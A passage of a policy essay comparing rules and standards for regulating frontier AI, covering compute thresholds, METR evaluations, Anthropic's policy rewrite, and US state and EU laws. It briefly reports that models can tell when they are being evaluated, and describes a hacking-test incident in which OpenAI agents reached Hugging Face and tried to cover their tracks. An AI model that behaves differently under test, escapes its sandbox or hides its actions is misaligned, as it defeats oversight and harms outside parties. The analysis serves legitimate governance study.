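But lack of knowledge was not the reason the chemical rule stayed the same. In 1996 two industry associations told OSHA that the unions' proposals would cost a great deal and achieve little. The EPA had decided that it could not define reactivity well enough to list chemicals on that basis, and the statute behind its rule required a list. After West, OSHA tried to narrow the exemption for retailers by memorandum, but a federal appeals court struck the memorandum down in 2016 because OSHA had skipped the formal procedure for making a standard. A legislature that wanted AI rules to keep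 up could choose a faster procedure, so OSHA's average reflects American administrative law more than it reflects rules in general.

AI still advances much faster than a seven-year rulemaking can follow. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks the model completes half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If OSHA had begun a rule on AI agents when GPT-4 came out and worked at its average pace, it would finish in 2030.

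### Computation as a measure of danger

Most lawmakers have based their rules on the amount of computation used to train a model instead of listing dangerous capabilities. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶ for its reporting requirements. Schuett and colleagues explain that computation is an attractive measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts. Capabilities can emerge unexpectedly during training, so a rule about what to do before training cannot depend on them. But computation is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk.

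Better training methods have weakened the link between computation and capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, after a little over two years, developers could match a model at a rule's computation threshold with only a tenth of the computation.

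In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold.

Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem or giving it better tools, neither of which adds to the total computation used in training. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train the earlier and generally weaker GPT-4.5, because it got more of the improvement from the later stages of training.

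The same trend makes the threshold too broad as well as too narrow. As chips get cheaper, more companies will use over 10²⁵ operations to train models well behind the frontier. Those companies will have to comply, while the developer of a more dangerous but more efficient model may not have to.

Schuett and colleagues reply that the threshold is only an initial filter. Developers whose models exceed it must assess their risks, and the result determines whether further requirements apply. This works well for harmless models above the threshold but does not address dangerous ones below it, which was also the flaw in the chemical list.

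New Jersey found a better way to decide which chemical processes to regulate. In 2002 it considered covering processes according to the heat that a reaction could release (100 calories per gram) and the blast that the quantity on site could produce, and it adopted a version of this the next year. Such a criterion can apply to a reaction that nobody has yet invented. The obvious equivalent for AI would be to measure dangerous capabilities directly. That would be harder than measuring heat, which a laboratory can do the same way in 2026 as in 1992, because tests of AI may have to change over time and a model may be able to tell that it is being tested.

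### Tests that stop working

METR's measurements show how quickly a test can go out of date. It released an enlarged set of tasks in January 2026. By May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because too few of the tasks were long enough. In June it said that its figures for a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were not robust. If a legislature had required developers in January to take extra precautions once a model reached 40 hours on METR's tasks, by summer nobody could have said with confidence which models had reached that threshold.

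A regulator could replace the tasks, but this would be expensive, because someone has to design work that would take a skilled person weeks and then pay people to do it. A model that recognises a test is harder to deal with. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. In pairs with one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group. The models dated from early to mid-2025, and newer ones are probably better at recognising tests.

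A model that recognises a test will not necessarily behave differently in it. But if it does, publishing the exact test in a rule years beforehand makes the problem worse, because descriptions of the test may end up in the training data.

Schuett and colleagues mention Volkswagen's gaming of a fixed emissions test. The company sold diesel cars with software that detected the test and turned the pollution controls fully on only while it lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. American regulators announced the violation in 2015, after researchers had measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. The emissions limit was sound, but everyone could predict the test procedure. Regulators could deal with that by adding tests that manufacturers did not know about in advance.

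AI regulators could do the same, and they could forbid developers from training models on the test material. But they cannot yet do the equivalent of driving the car, because checking how a model would behave when it had a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe would require giving it one.

### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in 2023 and amended several times since, is probably the closest thing AI has to a rulebook on catastrophic risk with a history of revision. Version 1.0 required tests for dangerous capabilities each time training computation grew fourfold, and tied precautions to a scale of "AI Safety Levels".

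*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) identified six problems with that version, including the following. The version assessed each model separately, although models that are safe individually might be dangerous together, as chemicals can be. It had difficulty accounting for improvements made after release. It counted only devastation "directly caused by an AI model", which would exclude a model that contributed to a war through an arms race. It also relied heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, but the testers may be less inventive than real criminals. Anthropic had not yet worked out the details of the higher safety levels, so the rules were least complete for the most dangerous models.

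In February 2026, 29 months after the first version, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. As one would expect if the argument from novelty is right, even a company with unusual expertise and no legislature to persuade could not keep its detailed commitments in place for three years.

But the rewrite also dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge had become harder to keep while rivals carried on, but no new capability had made it obsolete, and Anthropic was free to drop it. A statute would have been harder to change, which would have made it harder to replace the outdated tests but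 also harder to abandon the pledge.

### Hazards that nobody could foresee

A general duty also depends on what people knew. Negligence law covers only foreseeable harm, and OSHA's general duty clause covers only recognised hazards. If MCMT really had exploded without warning, T2's owners would have had a fair defence.

A rule will not name a hazard that nobody could have foreseen, and a developer that overlooked such a hazard was not negligent. For other hazards, the choice between a rule and a standard depends on who knows more, as in Shavell's comparison of liability with regulation. A standard works better than a detailed rule only when companies know more about the hazard than the government does, or learn about it sooner.

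This is probably common with frontier AI, since a model may do something alarming in its first week of training, months before anyone outside the company hears of it. T2's near misses were the same kind of warning. A jury could have held them against the company, but an inspector with a list could not. Schuett and colleagues observe that early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology, whereas with AI the industry knows more than the regulators.

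They also report that American nuclear regulation became less prescriptive from the 1990s because detailed requirements had burdened the industry without preventing major accidents such as Three Mile Island. This supports their doubts about rules, but it is an awkward precedent for starting with principles. By the 1990s the industry had decades of operating records from which to estimate how often pumps and valves failed. Regulators could loosen the rules because reactors had become familiar, whereas the case for principles in AI is based on how unfamiliar the models are.

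A general duty also raises Ramakrishnan's worry that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks. At least one chemical company that the CSB visited had compiled more than 60,000 reactivity test results, but the companies in the survey generally did not share such data, partly from fear of liability and partly to protect trade secrets. A fixed rule that requires developers to run certain tests and hand over the results leaves them less room to avoid investigating risks or to withhold what they find.

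### Regulators without accidents to learn from

Courts and the people who write rules both have little experience with rare disasters. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, compares types of safety regulation, drawing mainly on pipelines and offshore oil. The committee found the usual labels, "prescriptive" and "performance-based", too loose to be useful. It instead classified regulations by whether they specify the means a company must use or the end it must achieve, and whether they address one contributor to an accident or the overall risk. The AI examples below are invented.

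| | One contributor to an accident | The overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Means** | Encrypt model weights by a named method | Run a programme to find and control hazards |
| **Ends** | Keep a model's success rate on a set hacking test below 5 per cent | Do not cause a catastrophe |

OSHA's chemical rule belongs mostly in the top right cell, and liability for harm in the bottom right. The committee did not find any of the four generally best. The choice depends on the hazard, how capable the companies are, and whether the regulator has the staff to judge what they do. A requirement to run a safety programme is of little use if companies cannot assess their own hazards or inspectors cannot tell a good programme from one that exists only on paper.

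The committee also stressed how hard it is to tell whether a regulation prevents events that seldom happen anyway. If a rule cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance of twenty years without one would be about 82 per cent, compared with 67 per cent if the rule did nothing. A regulator with no disasters in that time would therefore have learned very little about whether its rule worked, and the same would be true of a regulator that had relied on a general duty.

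This weakens the hope, on which both sides rely, that rules will improve with experience. Schuett and colleagues expect principles to turn gradually into rules as best practice emerges, but with catastrophes it may be hard to know which practice was best.

Regulators can reduce the problem by collecting information about smaller failures. The chemical rule did this badly because companies had to investigate any incident that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release but did not have to send OSHA the report, so most of what they learned stayed in their own files. According to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Votes 5-0 to Recommend New OSHA, EPA*, investigators thought their count of 167 accidents was almost certainly too low. The board asked OSHA for this kind of data collection in 2002, but OSHA did not begin it until about 2014.

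### Which rules survive

The argument is strong against rules that specify a particular technique or test, but weak against most other rules, because drafting those requires much less foresight.

| Kind of rule | What the drafter has to foresee | How badly new capabilities damage it |
|---|---|---|
| Use a named safety technique | That the technique will keep working | Badly, unless the hazard is stable |
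| Pass a named test | Which capability will matter, and that the test can still measure it | Badly |
| Comply if training exceeds a set amount of computation | How computation relates to danger | Seriously, but changing the number is easy if the law allows it |
| Search for hazards by set steps before scaling up | Which steps tend to reveal unknown dangers | Moderately |
| Report incidents | What counts as an incident | Slightly, if the definition includes near misses |
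| Admit outside auditors | Who needs access, and to what | Slightly, though the auditors still need a criterion |
| Do not do something at all | Which conduct is too dangerous | Slightly, though a ban may outlive its reason |

Security rules are a partial exception to the first row. A rule that names an encryption method may need revising as attackers improve, but the hazard, theft of the weights, will stay the same from one model to the next. Drafters had the same advantage with fire and flammable liquids, which OSHA successfully covered as a class, but they lacked it with chemical reactions.

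Reporting rules can still fail if they describe incidents too narrowly. For instance, California's frontier AI law did not require a report of the attack on Hugging Face, although the attack is close to what the law's supporters feared. A duty to report any unauthorised access by a model to an outside system would have covered the attack, and drafters could have written such a rule in 2023 without predicting how the agents would get out.

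A rule can require a developer to let outsiders audit its models every six months, and new capabilities will not make that requirement out of date. But the auditors need criteria for judging the models. If they use a fixed checklist, it will go out of date like any other test, and if they use their own judgment, they are applying a standard.

Prohibitions are the rules best suited to unforeseen capabilities, because they don't depend on anyone working out what would go wrong. A ban on testing hacking agents on machines with any route to the internet would have applied in July 2026 whatever its drafters knew about the agents. It might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI already intended its sandbox to have no connection, but it would have made a violation easy to prove. However, a ban on publishing the weights of any model above some level of capability would stop useful releases as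 well as harmful ones, and its drafters would still have to define the level.

Almost all the rules that survive new capabilities specify what a developer must disclose, whom it must admit or what it must avoid. Neither these rules nor older court cases settle how much testing is enough or what result should stop a release, and a number fixed in a statute would go out of date fastest on those questions.

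## How current frontier AI laws divide the work between rules and standards

American laws on frontier AI consist mainly of the kinds of rules that hold up best as AI gains new capabilities. Developers must publish their safety policies, report certain incidents and, in Illinois, hire outside auditors, but no official sets a limit on how dangerous a model can be. The European Union, by contrast, imposes a general duty to reduce the largest risks, which a regulator can enforce. Several American states have come close to imposing such a duty but then backed away.

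### Open duties that did not last

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take reasonable care not to produce one with an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. To judge that care, a court would have looked at the developer's safety plan, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with similar companies' plans.

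Many startups and investors opposed the bill. Some critics complained that nobody could know what "reasonable care" required because no court had applied the phrase to a frontier model. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, and other supporters replied that developers already owed reasonable care under ordinary negligence law. They were right, but courts had not applied negligence law to frontier models either, so the uncertainty remained. The bill's main novelty was that it would have let the attorney general enforce the duty without an injured plaintiff. Late amendments narrowed this power by limiting penalties to violations that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

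Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, mainly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, which imposes no duty of reasonable care. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

New York enacted an open-ended duty in the first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which barred large developers from deploying a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* pointed out that the statute defined critical harm but left the meaning of "unreasonable risk" to later regulation or litigation. Before either could settle it, and before the act took effect, a March 2026 amendment replaced the act's main provisions.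 The new text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, contains no such ban.

Colorado also dropped an open duty, though its law did not concern catastrophic risk. Its AI Act of 2024 required reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by algorithms. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 with a law based on notices, before any court had ruled. None of these open duties lasted long enough for a court to interpret it.

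### One definition of catastrophe in three states

California, New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws built on what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the same core template. They share a definition of catastrophic risk, which the full text of the Californian statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) sets out. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

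- death or serious injury for more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion of damage to property, not counting falls in the value of shares.

In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

The two numbers work as rules, but the words around them are standards. A court would have to decide whether a one-in-10,000 chance of mass death is "material", a question much like the one about "likely" in the LabMD case. The phrase "single incident" may also exclude six separate thefts of $200 million each, even if the same flaw in a model allowed all six. An unforeseeable risk falls outside the definition, however large it is.

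None of the three laws forbids developers from creating a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers developers have to write about and which incidents they have to report. The California and New York legislatures both declared that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but they put those words in their statements of intent rather than among the duties they imposed. Both statutes preserve duties under other laws, so someone injured by a model can still sue for negligence.

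### Safety policies that bind their authors

All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of their duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" on ten topics, including how it protects unreleased model weights, uses outside assessors, and sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer must then follow its framework or pay a penalty.

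The legislature sets the topics a developer's framework must cover, and the developer writes the commitments. A specific commitment works like a rule once it is published, but the developer also decides how specific to be. If a developer promises to test every new model for three months and stops after two, it has plainly broken its framework. A rival that promises "appropriate testing" and stops after two weeks may have complied. New York officials would have a slightly better argument against the rival than California officials would, because New York requires developers to describe their practices "in detail".

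A developer can also revise its framework without anyone's approval, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. California's law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development in February 2026, and the law allows changes of that kind.

The ban on false statements has more force. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This is an open standard, but courts have decided many cases about misleading statements to consumers and investors, so a lawyer can advise on it with some confidence. The law firm Akerman loosely compares the Illinois act to federal securities law, because the act requires disclosure without letting the state decide which models are good or bad.

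### What developers have to report

The deadlines for reporting a "critical safety incident" are the clearest rules in the three laws. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident. New York and Illinois give it 72 hours from when it learns enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

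But most incidents count only after somebody has been hurt. There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

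The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the fourth kind could have applied. OpenAI's agents tried to cover their tracks, but they were taking a test of their hacking skills. Lawyers could dispute whether that test was designed to elicit deception, and whether an intrusion that exposed credentials showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Under this definition, a foreign government could steal a model's weights and the developer would not have to report the theft until it led to an injury.

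Under these laws, a state can seek a penalty as soon as a developer misses a deadline or violates its framework, even if no harm has occurred. But the duty to report mostly depends on harm, so regulators may never hear about most near misses.

New York can fix this without new legislation. The act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers. The office may adopt rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. Its power mostly covers disclosure, and the act doesn't clearly let it decide how much testing is enough.

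California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

### Auditors

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (November 2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that California would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions to find out whether developers were complying. Illinois tried to solve that problem with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

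The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties on frameworks and disclosure. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

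The auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year while one with strict commitments could fail. The report must also include a detailed assessment of internal controls, which leaves the auditor more room for judgment. But the act does not define good controls for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

California now regulates AI auditors but does not require audits. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which developers do not have to hire. Under the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants can propose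 their own benchmarks and methods for assessing risk, and the agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

SB 813 could still affect what reasonable care means in court. In a suit over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system under these standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the action. SB 1047 would have given a developer's safety plan much the same weight. A jury with no earlier decision to consult could at least compare the developer's conduct with an audit. But a developer with a clean audit could still lose, as the tug owners did in *The T.J. Hooper*.

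The Illinois audits begin on the day California's criteria are due, so the first Illinois auditors may have to start without them.

### The European Union's general duty

The EU's AI Act applies to "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage, so it covers much more than catastrophe and leaves more to interpretation.

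The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is only a presumption. A developer above it can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add a model below it if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it. The Commission can also change the number without a new act of the European Parliament. The Act therefore combines a fixed rule with a standard for cases the rule gets wrong, and none of the three American states has a similar mechanism.

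The main duties for these models are open-ended. A developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and ensure adequate cybersecurity. To show that it complies, it can rely on a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Most leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that has not signed must show that it complies in some other adequate way.

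The code turns some of the open-ended duties into rules. Signatories must always assess the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code also turns "without undue delay" into deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Hugging Face attack would probably have fallen under the five-day deadline, although OpenAI might have argued that the code did not cover unreleased experimental models.

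None of the laws below requires anyone to wait for harm before enforcing its duties.

| Law | Main fixed rules | Main open terms | Who gives the open terms content | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework; report incidents within 15 days | "Material" risk; "reasonable" statements | The developer, then the attorney general and courts | $1 million per violation |
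| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework; report within 72 hours; file ownership details | The same, plus a description "in detail" | The developer, a state office that can write rules, and courts | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | The same reporting deadline; a yearly audit | "Substantially complied" | The developer, its auditor, the attorney general and courts | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
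| California SB 813, from January 2027 | The state must publish criteria by 2028 | What makes an audit competent | A state agency and the auditors it designates | None, since audits are voluntary |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, enforceable since August 2026 | Notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold; the code's deadlines | "Mitigate" systemic risks; "adequate" security | The developer, the Commission and the EU's courts | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

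The penalties in the last column differ greatly for a large company. The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion of revenue up to $600 million, while New York could seek at most $3 million for a repeated violation. If delaying a release cost the developer $5 million a day, a $1 million penalty for a first violation would equal about five hours of delay.

### How a developer would find out what risk is acceptable

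The EU's AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks from their models but does not say how much risk may remain when they release one. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines mostly explain which models and companies these duties cover.

The code of practice is more helpful. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable, and it must justify in advance how it will decide this. For each risk, it normally defines a series of tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The signatory must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty.

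In a hypothetical example, a developer sets its critical tier for biological weapons at the point where untrained people using the model can complete half the steps of a difficult laboratory task. In its tests they complete 35 per cent. With a margin of ten percentage points, the developer judges the risk acceptable and releases the model. It seems to have followed the code's procedure. But the code has no equivalent of the British test of gross disproportion, and it contains no basis for deciding whether the tier should have been 50 per cent or 20, or why ten points is a wide enough margin.

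The lawyer could then look at competitors' published policies, but these set thresholds in different ways, and companies revise them often. She could also approach the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models and receives safety reports from every signatory. Its staff will probably develop a view on which margins are too small, much as staff at the US Federal Trade Commission did with data security. But the reports are largely confidential, so other developers will learn that view only if the office publishes it. European standards bodies could eventually write a technical standard, which developers could rely on instead of the code.

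A decision by the Commission or a court would settle what level of systemic risk is acceptable better than any of these, but no published decision appears to do so. The lawyer could tell her client today how to document an answer, but she would have to guess whether the regulator would accept it.

### Washington

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court.

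Most federal activity has concerned preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as invalid where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme, but neither the order nor the policy statement is a statute.

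The most important bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave generally applicable state law alone.

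In its original form, the bill would therefore have prevented states from adding the kinds of duty that hold up best over time, while leaving them with negligence and consumer protection law, whose meaning for frontier models is least clear. A federal law with strong rules could justify that. Critics also worried about how long preemption would last. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by the same two representatives in June, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, told Keith's panel that three years is "a lifetime in AI".

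On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a rewritten bill that would set a federal minimum and let more protective state laws survive. She has not released the full text. The rewrite would replace a clear bar on state laws with a standard for judges to interpret. Some cases would be easy, since a 72-hour deadline is plainly stricter than a 15-day one. But a court might struggle to decide whether an Illinois audit that checks a company against its own ambitious framework is more protective than a federal audit that uses a short official checklist.

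According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but the form their AI legislation will take is still unclear.

### Enforcement so far

Two of the three state laws cannot have produced any decisions yet. The RAISE Act and the Illinois act both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

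California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but the state's attorney general based his November case against OpenAI on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than the statute. Proving that a developer broke its own framework would be simpler than proving a nuisance, but the penalty would be at most $1 million per violation. The ruling would also interpret only that developer's promises, and its competitors have made different ones. No published decision appears to have interpreted an open term in SB 53.

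There may never be many court rulings on what these standards require, because only the state attorney general can sue for penalties under California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. New York's act also expressly gives private citizens no right to sue over a violation. But because the laws share wording, a California ruling on what makes a risk "material" would be useful to a judge in Illinois, though not binding.

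The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It can request information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, take a model off the market and impose fines. A request for information is normally an early step, and the Commission may learn a great deal from it. But when the Commission asks one developer about its safety margin, other developers do not learn what margin would be enough.

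If a company contested a fine, the EU's courts would give a public answer, but that could take more than a decade. The Commission opened its investigation of Google's shopping service in 2010, fined the company €2.42 billion in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. At that pace, a case over a model released this month would reach a final ruling in 2040.
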